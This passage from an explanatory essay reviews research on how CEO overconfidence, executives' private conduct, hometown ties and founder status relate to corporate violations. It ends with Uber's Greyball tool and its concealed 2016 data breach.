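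They found clearer links in two larger samples. The first covered 92 computer hardware and software companies, eight of which had an enforcement release. Companies with higher overconfidence scores were more likely to be among the eight. But the scores were based on the chief executive's pay relative to the next executive's and, in one version, the size of the photograph in the annual report. Both indicators come from the 2007 narcissism index, so the result can't distinguish overconfidence from narcissism. Relative pay accounted for most of the result, and high relative pay may simply reflect a chief executive's power.

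The second sample compared 167 companies with enforcement releases to 53,275 yearly observations of companies without them. Where option data were available, 67 percent of the accused companies had an overconfident chief executive by a measure similar to Holder67, compared with 45 percent of the others. The link remained after controlling for company size, growth and executives' pay.

They also built a score from company decisions, such as heavy investment, acquisitions and debt, on the theory that overconfident leaders overspend. By this score, 61 percent of the accused companies and 47 percent of the others were overconfident. But the score's correlation with the option-based measure was only about 0.07 or 0.08, far lower than it should be for two good measures of the same trait. Investment and acquisitions accounted for most of the score, and both could lead to an enforcement release for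 reasons other than overconfidence. For example, a company that is expanding quickly needs to impress lenders.

### Shareholder lawsuits and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Overconfidence could also expose executives to lawsuits over what they tell investors. In a securities class action, shareholders sue together because they bought shares after a false or misleading statement and then lost money. They can win by proving recklessness rather than a deliberate lie. A chief executive who believes her own excessive forecasts, or delays bad news because she expects to fix the problem, clearly risks such a suit.

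Banerjee and colleagues studied 1,375 such lawsuits in more than 20,000 yearly observations of American companies between 1996 and 2012. Shareholders sued in about 4.5 percent of the years when a company's chief executive was not overconfident. After adjusting for other differences between companies, the researchers estimated a rate of about 5.5 percent under overconfident chief executives. That is nearly a quarter higher, but it amounts to about ten more lawsuits per thousand company-years. The risk also rose with overconfidence among other senior executives, but not among junior ones.

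Misreporting could itself make a chief executive look overconfident, because a false statement can push up the share price and move her options into the money. The researchers found this explanation unlikely, because they got similar results when they measured overconfidence only after the lawsuit, and when they counted how often newspapers described a chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic".

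The share price is also a concern because shareholders sue after a steep fall, and shares that have climbed a long way have further to fall. The link held when the researchers removed the part of the measure associated with the previous year's return. But a chief executive can be labelled overconfident because of gains built up over many years, so this correction probably removes only some of the influence of past success.

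The study compared the years before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act made chief executives certify the accounts and required fully independent audit committees, while new stock exchange rules required most directors to be independent. Between 1996 and 2001, companies with overconfident chief executives were significantly more likely to face a class action. Between 2002 and 2008, the difference was no longer statistically significant with all controls included. The change was clearer, though not in every test, among companies whose boards had not already met the new standards.

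*Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* found a similar pattern in business decisions. After the act, overconfident chief executives invested less, took fewer risks, paid higher dividends and made better acquisitions, and their companies performed better. Banerjee and colleagues saw no such changes at companies that had already complied. A general change in the economy would probably have affected both groups, so this comparison considerably strengthens the case for oversight.

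Changes in pay may explain some of the fall in lawsuits, however. An accounting rule that took effect in December 2005 made options less attractive to companies, which then granted fewer of them. Banerjee and colleagues found that the risk of a lawsuit fell after this change for overconfident chief executives who had received much of their pay in options. Much of the 2002–2008 period came after the rule, so the weaker link in those years may reflect both closer oversight and smaller incentives to take risks.

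Schrand and Zechman found little sign that oversight mattered. Their 36 misreporting companies were much like the matched companies in board size, board composition and the presence of large shareholders. But the sample was small, and these are crude measures of how closely directors check the accounts. Schrand and Zechman leave open whether monitoring can restrain an optimistic executive. Sarbanes-Oxley provides better evidence because it changed the boards of many companies at once, for reasons unrelated to any one chief executive.

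*CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, a meta-analysis by Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023), linked overconfidence to better company performance. Many boards will therefore want to hire overconfident chief executives, so stricter checks on the accounts may be a more realistic safeguard than not hiring them.

### Injuries and labour disputes

If overconfident chief executives were careless about rules in general, their companies should also have worse records on safety and the treatment of workers. The evidence on safety is mixed. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023), in *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, found higher injury rates under overconfident chief executives and traced them to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The link was weaker where unions were stronger and corporate governance was more effective.

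*Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, found that companies led by overconfident chief executives had fewer industrial accidents, using data from 1992 to 2015. This was apparently because they spent more on research and new equipment, and newer machines tend to be safer. The difference was largest at companies short of cash or credit, where a more cautious leader might have put off replacing an old machine.

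Both findings could be true, because an injury rate and a count of industrial accidents measure different things. New machinery might prevent a serious equipment failure while a heavier workload causes more strained backs and cut hands. But these two studies are the closest thing here to a replication, and they found effects in opposite directions, so it would be unwise to rely on either one alone.

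The findings also have conflicting implications for oversight. Chen and colleagues found that good governance reduced the harm from overconfidence. In the accident study, Banerjee and colleagues found that Sarbanes-Oxley weakened the benefit, presumably because overconfident chief executives cut back their investment. If so, the reform that helped protect shareholders from misleading statements may have left some workers with older machines.

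The results for labour disputes differ again. Rayfield and Unsal matched companies with charges of unfair labour practices filed between 2000 and 2014 at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. Companies with overconfident chief executives faced at least one charge in 14 percent of years, compared with 18 percent for other companies. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for company size, age, profitability and industry.

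Rayfield and Unsal suggest that overconfident leaders avoid disputes because lawsuits would use up money they want to invest. Differences in union membership are a simpler explanation. Unions filed around 60 percent of the charges, and the main analysis does not account for how many of a company's own workers belonged to one. Younger, faster-growing companies may have had fewer union members to file a complaint. A charge also does not prove an offence, and the people who filed these charges withdrew most of them.

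Other traits may matter more for safety. Researchers writing in Claims Journal (2026) report about 24 percent fewer workplace injuries at companies whose chief executives grew up amid severe floods, earthquakes or other disasters. Their tests suggested that risk avoidance did not explain the difference. They think early hardship may have made these executives more concerned for others, a trait that measures based on share options would not detect.

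Kutter likewise found no consistent link between chief executives' safety records and their records on financial offences. Overconfidence seems to be a modest warning sign for misleading statements to investors, because a leader's beliefs about the future go directly into what the company publishes, but it does little to predict how the same company treats its workers.

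## Executives who break rules in private life

Researchers can only infer narcissism and overconfidence from evidence such as photographs, pay or unexercised options. They can instead look at what executives have done outside the office, such as breaking traffic laws or lying about a degree. This approach assumes people behave fairly consistently in different situations, so someone who ignores rules at home will probably ignore some at work too.

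Several kinds of private conduct are associated with more misconduct at the company, and the association is strongest for executives with a criminal or traffic record. But much of the evidence could also reflect the kind of company that hires these executives, or the closer scrutiny they attract.

### Legal records and lavish spending

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, studied executives who had broken the law and executives who spent lavishly. As Dey (2022) explains in *When Hiring CEOs, Focus on Character*, private investigators helped the researchers search the legal records of more than 1,000 American executives. The researchers found that 18 percent of chief executives had a record, for anything from a minor traffic offence to drug crimes or domestic violence.

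The researchers compared companies where fraud had occurred with similar companies where it had not. Companies whose chief executive had a record were more than twice as likely to be involved in fraud, and those chief executives were seven times more likely to be named as perpetrators. If 1 percent of all companies committed fraud, the rate would still be only about 1.7 percent under chief executives with a record, compared with 0.85 percent under the rest.

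Drexel University's *Sex, Lies and Indiscretions by Executives Can Cost Their Firms Millions* (2018) suggests that companies in "shady" industries, which comply poorly with federal rules, may deliberately hire managers of low integrity. Fraud might then be likely under anyone such a company would choose. This explains the doubling better than the sevenfold difference. Investigators may also be quicker to suspect someone with a record.

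Researchers can study insider trading without relying on investigators, because they can calculate the profit on every trade that executives report. Dey and her colleagues found that executives with a record made more money trading their own company's shares, and that profits rose with the seriousness of the offence. These trades are not necessarily illegal. Safeguards such as independent boards and bans on trading at certain times reduced the profits of executives with traffic tickets, but had little effect on the profits of those who had committed serious crimes.

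Davidson and colleagues found no link between chief executives' lavish spending and committing fraud personally. They classed chief executives as materialistic if they had a home worth twice the local median, a car worth more than $75,000 or a boat over 25 feet long, and 58 percent met at least one of these tests. But materialistic chief executives ran companies with looser controls, where boards monitored less closely and share-based pay was used more. Other executives at these companies committed more fraud, and the accounts contained more unintentional errors.

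The unintentional errors are good evidence that the link runs through the company's controls, because careless checking would lead to innocent accounting mistakes and a chief executive's own dishonesty would not. Causation could still run the other way, since a weak board may overpay its chief executive, who then spends the money on luxuries such as a boat. A later study of about 300 banks found weaker risk management under materialistic chief executives but also higher returns, so some boards may have accepted the extra risk.

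Employees' ratings of their companies can provide more direct evidence of corporate culture than the chief executive's possessions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) describes research based on such ratings.

### Suspiciously well-timed donations

Searching court records is slow, so *Corner-Cutters* (Yost and Yu, 2023) looks for a sign of rule-bending in the filings of all American public companies. An executive who gives shares to charity can deduct their market value from taxable income, so a gift on the day the price peaks saves the most tax. For many years, executives could report a gift up to 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, so they could look back for the best day and claim to have donated then, which would probably be tax fraud. Others may have reported the true date but used inside information to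 choose it.

In one case, the share price ranged from about $70 to $158 during the year. The executive reported a gift of shares 11 months after supposedly making it on the day of the peak. At a tax rate of 40 percent, the deduction would be worth about $63 a share at the peak, compared with $28 at the lowest price.

If executives gave stock on random days, about 5 percent of gifts would fall on days when the stock price was in the top 5 percent for the year. The actual figure was about 16.5 percent. Yost and Yu call executives "tax aggressive" if at least 30 percent of their gifts fall on such days. Some innocent executives will meet this threshold by chance. Someone who makes three gifts on random days has a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) of making at least one on a top day, and one gift in three is enough to meet the threshold.

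Yost and Yu compared the label with penalties in Violation Tracker, using 65,044 firm-years between 1999 and 2019. Companies had at least one violation in 15.7 percent of years. The chance was higher when at least one top executive was tax aggressive, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Other companies, adjusting for industry, size and finances | 5.3 points |
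| Closely matched companies | 3.8 to 4.1 points |
| Label based only on donations up to that time | 3.5 to 4.3 points |
| After a tax-aggressive executive leaves | 3.2-point fall |
| After a tax-aggressive executive arrives | 2.6-point rise |
| Same company in different years | 1.6 points |

Judging by the last row, most of the 5.3-point gap seems to reflect lasting differences between companies. The remaining 1.6 points are about a tenth of the average rate. The changes in violations after these executives arrived or left are better evidence that the executives matter, because violations showed no unusual trend beforehand. But the board may have hired the executive to carry out cost cuts it had already decided on.

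Yost and Yu also applied the same rule to gifts made at fairly high but unremarkable prices and found no link with violations, so the main result is unlikely to come merely from employing executives who give often. In another check, they assigned the tax-aggressive label to random firm-years 1,000 times and never obtained as strong a result. This is weaker evidence, because a test that randomizes individual years is much easier to pass than Jarosiewicz and Ross's, which simulated whole careers.

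The link was clearest for safety and employment offences and barely detectable for financial ones. It was about 64 percent weaker at companies where large investors owned an unusually high share, and about 77 percent weaker at companies based in states with strong unions. An executive's willingness to break rules therefore seems to matter less when large investors or unions can object.

The timing of share donations may not remain a useful indicator for long, because since April 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required gifts of shares to be reported within two business days. An earlier indicator, whether an executive had benefited from backdated stock options, no longer had a statistically significant link with violations after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set the same deadline for reporting option grants.

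### Scandals in the press

Walkling, Cline and Yore (2017), in *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions*, studied 219 alleged personal indiscretions unconnected with the company's business, along with 106 related observations. The cases date from between 1978 and 2012, according to WVXU, a public radio station. *Sex, lies, and CEOs* (Hodgson, 2015) reports that almost half were sexual, a third involved dishonesty, and substance abuse and violence each made up about a tenth.

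When the news came out, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.6 percent, or by 4.1 percent ($226 million) when the accused was the chief executive. Companies also gained fewer major customers and joint-venture partners afterward. These figures measure lost trust rather than corporate rule-breaking, but the companies were also more likely to manipulate their earnings and to face shareholder lawsuits or federal fraud charges over unrelated matters.

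Closer scrutiny after a scandal could explain the lawsuits and charges. It is less likely to explain the manipulated earnings, which researchers calculate from the published accounts. However, *The Agency Costs of Managerial Indiscretions* (2013), an earlier draft, measured earnings in the year of the disclosure, so the result is not a forecast. The chance that a chief executive leaves rises by 41 percent after an indiscretion, and a successor who immediately writes off doubtful assets could also make the accounts look unusual.

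The draft also considers whether boards leak scandals as a "convenient excuse" to remove executives who are performing badly, but finds no evidence that poor results made disclosure more likely. Boards kept most of the accused executives, according to *The Market Price of Managerial Indiscretions* (Cline, Walkling and Yore, 2018).

### Chief executives who work near home

An executive may also obey the rules because she has a lot to lose if caught breaking them. In *Born to behave*, Lei, Petmezas and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by comparing chief executives who worked within 100 miles of their birthplace with those who worked further away. They expected people to care more about their reputation near their birthplace, where family and old friends would hear of any wrongdoing.

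The sample covers 1,595 chief executives at 1,268 American companies between 1992 and 2018. Signs of accounting fraud, including restatements and shareholder lawsuits, appeared in 5.2 percent of company-years. The rate was 1.5 percentage points lower under chief executives who worked near home. Financial offences were also 0.7 percentage points less likely under them, a difference equal to about 30 percent of the average rate. The link was stronger for chief executives who had worked longer in their home state and in places with more local investors, which is consistent with an explanation based on reputation.

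Local loyalty could produce some of the same results. Investors who know the chief executive's family may be slower to sue, which would lower the recorded rate of fraud without changing her behaviour. Lei and colleagues expect the opposite, because they argue that neighbours watch local chief executives more closely and so may detect more fraud. They also found a difference in accounting adjustments, which do not depend on anyone complaining. It is in the same direction as the difference in fraud, but is only 6 percent of a standard deviation.

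Boards that choose local candidates may also be more cautious in general. The result held when the researchers controlled for board strength, and when they looked at changes of chief executive after a death, illness or dismissal. That last test would be stronger if it excluded dismissals. The researchers could trace the birthplaces of only 1,888 of the 6,543 American-born chief executives, and those 1,888 may be unusually prominent.

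Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded in *Doing right at home* that ties to a hometown affect several types of corporate misconduct. Upbringing may matter separately from reputation. AlphaGalileo's *Where Financial Advisors Grew Up Influences Their Business Ethics* describes research suggesting that the norms where financial advisers grew up shape their later conduct. An effect of upbringing would depend on which hometown a person came from, and it would persist wherever they later worked. But Lei and colleagues' result held after they accounted for corruption in the chief executive's birth state, so reputation seems the better explanation. If so, the same person might behave worse after taking a job across the country, and a board could not treat a clean record near home as proof of good character.

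### Whether conduct predicts better than personality

A legal record has an advantage over a narcissism score based on pay and publicity, because an executive's later success cannot cause an old conviction. The other measures depend more on the job. Owning an expensive home depends on pay, and only executives who own company shares can time donations of them.

None of these studies tests whether a legal record or a personality score better predicts later violations at the same companies. Lei and colleagues came closest, finding that the link with birthplace remained after they controlled for overconfidence. This suggests that birthplace adds some information, but not that it predicts better than overconfidence. Comparing results across studies is unreliable because they measure different outcomes in different samples.

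Yost and Yu's results suggest that even a statistically strong warning sign may add little to a forecast. Their model explained 36.1 percent of the variation in the number of violations when it included the tax-aggressive label. It explained 35.7 percent when it instead included the label for unremarkable donations, which had no link to violations. Adding a separate term for each company and accounting for yearly changes in each industry raised the figure to 71.1 percent. This suggests that someone trying to predict violations should look at the company's own record before its executives' donations, although these percentages don't measure forecasting accuracy.

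Dey advises boards to treat offences as warning signs, especially recent or repeated ones, but does not recommend rejecting a candidate over a speeding ticket. She also notes that boards rarely run background checks on internal candidates. Her advice seems reasonable, since a check costs little and may lead to useful questions. Regulators have been more cautious about using private behaviour to predict fraud, partly because of privacy concerns.

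### Offences nobody discovers

An executive with no record may have broken rules without being caught, which can make a real link look weaker than it is. In an invented example, 40 percent of executives break rules in private, and half of those get a record. Companies run by private rule-breakers, with or without a record, commit fraud at a rate of 4 percent, compared with 1 percent for other companies. The group without a record contains 20 undetected rule-breakers for every 60 law-abiding people, so its fraud rate is 1.75 percent. A comparison based on records would therefore show slightly more than double the risk of fraud, even though private rule-breaking quadruples it.

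Private rule-breaking can also appear linked to corporate fraud because some executives are more likely to be found out. Suppose all executives break rules equally often, at home and at work, but some are careless. The careless ones will collect more speeding fines and more fraud charges, so a record of fines will seem to predict fraud when it only predicts getting caught. Fame could have a similar effect, because newspapers are more likely to report an affair if readers have heard of the person.

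National court registers solve part of this problem because they don't depend on press interest. *Family Matters*, a study of Finnish records by Kallunki, Kallunki and colleagues, found that executives were more likely to commit financial offences if their parents had done so. The data cover nearly 76,000 chief executives and directors between 1995 and 2019, according to the University of Oulu's *Family background strongly linked to financial misconduct by corporate executives*. But a register contains only offences that the authorities discovered, and they may look more closely at a family they have already investigated.

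## Whether founders break more rules than hired chief executives

Investors and regulators can easily find out whether a chief executive founded the company, but the evidence is too inconsistent for them to treat this as a warning sign of rule-breaking. American studies find fewer environmental violations and lawsuits at companies run by their founders, but more workplace injuries and no clear difference in accounting fraud. These studies mostly cover listed companies, so they leave out the great majority of founders.

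### Reasons to expect more violations, or fewer

A founder often owns a large block of shares and has usually had years to choose the other executives and directors. Khanna and colleagues found that fraud was more common and less often detected at companies where more of the executives and directors had joined during the current chief executive's tenure. At a company that its founder has always run, nearly all of them could have joined during that tenure.

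Founders also seem to be more overconfident than hired chief executives. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, studied companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American listed companies. They measured overconfidence by the tone of chief executives' tweets and remarks on earnings calls, by their companies' profit forecasts, and by how they exercised their stock options. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and on the calls. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, a survey of Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risks and attributed this to overconfidence. The gap was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board, though one would expect it to be larger if power made founders reckless.

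The opposite prediction is that founders break fewer rules because they have more to lose. Many regard the company as their life's work, and in a scandal they could lose their reputation and most of their wealth at once. Nishikawa (2020), in *Three Essays on Risks of Firms Led by Founder-CEOs*, found a pattern that fits both predictions. In S&P 1500 companies between 2001 and 2014, founders took more operational risk but less financial risk. They may be willing to take a risk on a new product but avoid debts that could make them lose the company.

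Bouwmeester and Matthaei found more violations at companies that paid executives more in shares and options, so having a lot of money at stake does not necessarily make someone careful. Founders' shareholdings differ somewhat from this kind of pay. An executive with options gains when the share price rises and can lose no more than the options are worth, while a founder with a fortune in shares bears the full loss if the price falls.

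Some indirect evidence for attachment comes from China. *Insider CEOs and Corporate Misconduct* (2025) covers 2,065 listed companies between 2013 and 2023, and finds fewer violations under chief executives who had already worked at the company than under those hired from outside. It attributes this partly to loyalty. However, it compares different companies, and a company in trouble may be more likely to look outside for a new leader. Most of these insiders were presumably long-serving employees, so the result is weak evidence about founders themselves.

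### Different offences, different answers

*Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations* (Abebe and Acharya, 2022) examines major environmental violations at S&P 1500 companies between 2009 and 2018. Founder-led companies were less likely to have a violation and had fewer of them. As companies got older, the relationship reversed, and founder-led companies had more violations.

Abebe and Acharya expected founders to become less effective as their companies aged. A founder who knew every site manager at a young company may know hardly any 30 years later. Selection could also produce the reversal, because most founders of old companies have retired, died or been replaced by their boards, and the few still in charge may be unusually hard to remove. Under either explanation, it isn't safe to assume that founders pollute less regardless of a company's age.

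By contrast, evidence on workplace safety suggests that founders do worse than hired chief executives. In *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?*, Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik (2022) used 31,924 yearly records of injuries and illnesses at individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Workers had fewer injuries under chief executives with structural power, which comes from formal position, and more under those with ownership power, which comes from a personal stake in the company. In a later paper, *Nothing to fear*, Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues summarised this study as showing that founders have worse safety records.

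This complicates the argument that founders are dangerous because they are powerful. If power over the board led chief executives to neglect safety, structural power should also have been associated with more injuries. Haga and his co-authors suggest that chief executives benefit personally from a good safety record and that powerful ones are better at getting employees to take safety seriously. This doesn't explain why ownership should have the opposite effect. One possibility is that an owner keeps more of each dollar saved by spending less on safety.

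*Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* (Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser, 2014) gives little support to another possible explanation, that founders' companies are young. Across single-site firms in Pennsylvania, it found little overall correlation between a firm's age and its risk of injuries that caused lost workdays. Most of those firms are much smaller than the ones in studies of chief executives, so this is only a rough check.

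### A quarter of the scandals

Hodgson reports that almost a quarter of the chief executives in the study of 219 personal indiscretions were founders, and connects this with founders' power over their boards. But without knowing founders' share of all chief executives, we can't tell from this figure whether they are more prone to indiscretions than hired chief executives.

Estimates of that share vary widely. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found founders in charge of 11 percent of the largest American public companies. A later study of the S&P 1500, which includes many smaller companies, found them in charge in 31 percent of company-years. Taking "almost a quarter" as 24 percent, the relative risk for founders is

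(24 / founders' share) ÷ (76 / everyone else's share)

If founders make up 11 percent of all chief executives, they were about two and a half times as likely as other chief executives to appear in the study, but if they make up 31 percent, they were about 30 percent less likely. The correct share depends on which companies the cases came from. Even with the correct share, fame could distort the comparison, since founders may be better known than hired chief executives and therefore more likely to be included.

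### How often the regulator investigates founders

The 31 percent figure comes from *Patrolling the Securities Laws* (Bai, Khurana and Wang, 2023), the most useful study of whether founders face unequal scrutiny. An investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission usually begins with a tip, complaint or referral. Staff make initial inquiries, decide whether to open a formal investigation, and recommend charges if they find enough evidence. The public normally hears only about cases that reach the end of this process.

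Bai and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of closed investigations, including those that never led to charges. They matched the records with 26,751 yearly observations of 2,882 companies between 1997 and 2016. They compared founder-led companies with others, adjusting for differences such as size, industry, share-price volatility and past investigations.

| Outcome | Average rate | Difference under founders |
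|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed investigation | 4.4% | 0.8 points higher |
| Official letter querying the annual report | 27% | 2 points higher |
| Enforcement release | 1.4% | No significant difference |
| Any lawsuit | 20% | 12 points lower |
| Shareholder lawsuit | About 13% | 11 points lower |

The regulator investigated founder-led companies more often than those with hired chief executives, and the difference equaled 18 percent of the average investigation rate. But it did not take more enforcement action against founder-led companies. They also had no more restatements that reduced past profits, and their discretionary accruals were slightly smaller.

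The results for lawsuits agree with Nishikawa, who found in a separate sample of American public companies that founder-led firms were less likely to be sued. But the gap for shareholder lawsuits, about 85 percent of the average rate, is so large that it is hard to believe, and it was significant only at the 10 percent level. The direction of the gap is also surprising, because earlier research by Banerjee and colleagues found more class actions under overconfident chief executives, and founders appear to be more overconfident. Shareholders may have sued founder-led companies less because those companies did better. In the study by Bai and colleagues, they earned higher returns on their assets and had less volatile share prices, which would give shareholders less reason to sue.

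Even that explanation is uncertain, because Nishikawa found that investors treated founder-led companies as riskier overall. Both researchers studied the S&P 1500 over largely the same years but adjusted for different factors. If the choice of adjustments can change the result for stock market risk, which is easy to measure, it could easily change the result for rare events such as fraud.

### Why the regulator might look harder

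Bai and colleagues argue that the regulator screens founders because of their characteristics rather than because it has found signs of bad accounting. Investigations were more common when founders took a larger share of the top five executives' pay, which the study uses as a measure of power, and when they held more valuable unexercised options, which it uses as a measure of overconfidence. Moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter on the overconfidence measure raised the chance of an investigation by 1.2 percentage points.

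Founders whose names people searched for more often on Google were also more likely to face an investigation. The regulator relies partly on tips, so a famous founder could attract more investigations even if no official singles founders out. Officials might also fear looking negligent if they ignored someone so visible.

Bai and colleagues also claim that having a founder in charge causes the extra investigations, but their evidence for this is weaker. One test uses whether the chief executive had founded another company before. They assume that earlier ventures affect investigations of the current company only by making the chief executive more likely to be its founder. But someone who has started several companies may well be more famous and more willing to take risks, and the study links both to investigations.

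A better test looks at companies whose founders left because of death or illness. The article gives the resulting fall in the chance of an investigation as 18 percentage points in one place and 15 percent in another. A fall of 18 points cannot be typical of founder-led companies, because the regulator investigates only about 5 percent of them in a given year. Either the few companies in this test were investigated far more often than usual before the founder left, or the estimate is wrong.

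### How scrutiny changes the record

Recorded violations depend on detection as well as conduct, so unequal scrutiny can distort a comparison between founders and hired chief executives. The figures from Bai and colleagues imply that the regulator investigates founder-led companies in about 5.0 percent of years and other companies in about 4.2 percent, a ratio of roughly 1.2. If detection rises in the same proportion, founders who committed as many offences as hired chief executives would have 20 percent more recorded violations. Equal numbers of recorded violations would then mean that founders committed about 17 percent fewer offences (1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83).

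If founders are investigated more often than hired chief executives, the lack of any difference in enforcement releases might mean that founders commit less accounting fraud. But more investigations may not uncover proportionally more fraud. If the additional investigations came from weak tips about famous people, most would find nothing, and equal records would mean roughly equal conduct. A founder with a loyal board may also be better at hiding an offence, so founders could have equal records despite worse conduct.

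The sample is also too small to settle the matter. Enforcement releases affected only about 375 of the company-years. A 20 percent difference in the rate would be a little over a quarter of a percentage point, and the margin of error is at least that large.

Unequal scrutiny probably affects the findings on pollution and injuries less. Environmental inspectors visit factories and have less reason than a securities regulator to care who the chief executive is. Injury counts depend on companies recording injuries honestly, but not on a regulator choosing whom to investigate. Fame is therefore a less plausible explanation for founders having better environmental records but worse safety records.

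### The founders missing from the data

A study of listed companies can include a founder only if the company survived long enough to sell shares to the public and the founder was still in charge. Most start-ups never go public. Such a study would leave out Theranos, which never listed, and Uber under its founder, who stepped down as chief executive before the company listed.

This survivorship problem could make founders look better than they are. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 start-ups, 200 have founders who habitually break rules. Ten percent of the other 800 founders take their companies public, but only 4 percent of the rule-breakers do, because investors remove them or regulators close their companies. A study of public companies would then include 80 rule-abiding founders and eight rule-breakers, so rule-breakers would make up about 9 percent of the founders in the data, compared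 with 20 percent of all founders.

The bias can also run in the other direction, because ignoring rules may help a start-up grow faster than competitors that obey them. If 20 percent of the rule-breakers reached the stock market, they would make up 40 of 120 listed founders, or one in three. Researchers can't tell which case is closer to the truth by studying only listed companies.

Selection among founders continues after a company lists. Nishikawa cites earlier studies in which founders ran 40 to 65 percent of companies when they first sold shares to the public, compared with about 11 percent of large listed companies. Many of the founders who left had retired or sold up. But if boards tend to remove founders who get into trouble, those who remain will have cleaner records than founders in general. A penalty imposed after a founder leaves also makes founders' records look cleaner if it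 is counted against the hired successor.

### Private companies

Private companies avoid part of this problem. In *Why Private Firms Misbehave*, Asai, Harada and colleagues (2025) followed 99,364 small and medium-sized Japanese construction companies between 2010 and 2024. They recorded official sanctions for offences such as falsifying documents, breaching safety standards and rigging bids. Companies received a sanction in only 0.4 percent of years.

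The study did not identify founders directly. It classed a company as a family firm if the chief executive's surname appeared in its name, and measured the chief executive's ownership stake. Neither was significantly related to sanctions overall. Family firms received somewhat more sanctions when they were more profitable, but the effect was small. If return on assets rose by 10 percentage points, the chance of a sanction rose by about 0.04 percentage points more at a family firm than elsewhere, which is around a tenth of the average sanction rate.

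Asai and colleagues' estimate is for family firms, so it is not quite a test of founders. The typical company in the sample was about 30 years old, and many of the chief executives of these firms were probably founders' children or grandchildren. The study also included a fixed effect for each company, so the estimate depends entirely on companies whose status changed, for example when a relative handed over to an outsider.

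A family construction firm is also a poor guide to a start-up backed by venture capital, whose investors often sit on the board and press for rapid growth. To compare founders fairly with hired chief executives at such start-ups, researchers would have to follow every company from its first investment, including those that failed, and record each violation under the chief executive in office when it occurred.

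## Uber: rule-breaking before and after a change of chief executive

People often cite Uber, the ride-hailing company, as proof that a company's respect for the law depends on who runs it. Under its co-founder Travis Kalanick, Uber operated in cities that considered its service illegal, evaded inspectors and hid a large theft of data. Dara Khosrowshahi replaced him as chief executive in 2017, disclosed the theft and apologised for past mistakes.

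Uber's change of chief executive is an informal test of whether Kalanick was the main cause of its rule-breaking. If he was, most of it should have stopped when he left, while practices that came from the business itself should have continued. The results are mixed. Uber seems to have become more open with regulators, but some of the change began before Kalanick resigned, and London refused Uber a licence more than two years after he left.

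### When changing the law is part of the plan

Most cities limit who may carry passengers for money, and Uber's main service let ordinary car owners do it through an app. In December 2014, for example, Uber launched in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. The city sued, Uber paused the service within two weeks, and by the following spring Portland had changed its rules to let Uber operate.

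Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use that term for this kind of business, in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. A company enters a market where the law is unclear or hostile and grows until it is "too big to ban". It then asks its users to put pressure on politicians, who would be taking away something many voters like if they banned it.

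An invented example shows why this can pay. Suppose a company expects $2 million in fines for operating in a city without a licence. It sees a 50 percent chance that the city will then legalise the service, which would make the local business worth $20 million. The expected gain is

0.5 × $20m − $2m = $8m

A cautious chief executive who cared only about profit could make this calculation and decide to launch, so violations of this kind are weak evidence that a chief executive is impulsive or likes breaking rules. The leader still matters because somebody has to choose the strategy, but investors who like the strategy may also look for a founder willing to carry it out.

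Legal scholars disagree about how bad such rule-breaking is. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that it can create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. Collier, Dubal and Carter are less positive in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, which examines Uber's dealings with American cities, legislatures and courts. They find that Uber disregarded the existing rules and then largely got the new rules it wanted. Uber's critics were sometimes wrong about the law. In London, taxi and minicab groups argued that its cars carried illegal meters, but the High Court disagreed.

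Regulatory entrepreneurship explains open defiance much better than secret violations. A company that wants voters to defend it has to let them see what it is doing, and hiding a data breach cannot help it change a law.

### The record under Kalanick

Uber used a software tool called Greyball to identify officials and stop them from catching its drivers. A New York Times investigation quoted by OODA Loop found that Uber had used it in Boston, Paris and Las Vegas, and in countries including Australia, Italy and South Korea. The tool was in use as early as 2014, as part of a wider programme against people Uber thought were misusing its service. Uber's lawyers had approved it, so it was not the work of a few rogue employees. Greyball partly fits the strategy of growing too big to ban, because it gave Uber more time in cities that deemed its service illegal, as The Huffington Post's *Uber Has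 A Secret Program Called ‘Greyball’ It Uses To Evade Police* (2017) put it. But it kept officials and voters from seeing how Uber was operating.

Separately from the taxi law issues, hackers stole information about tens of thousands of Uber drivers in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber's security when hackers stole data again in October 2016. *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives the fullest account. The hackers got in much the same way as in 2014 and took the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. They also took the details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

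Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign an agreement that described the theft as research. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, told Kalanick that they had signed, but did not tell Uber's general counsel. Nobody told the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan approved new statements telling the agency that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted.

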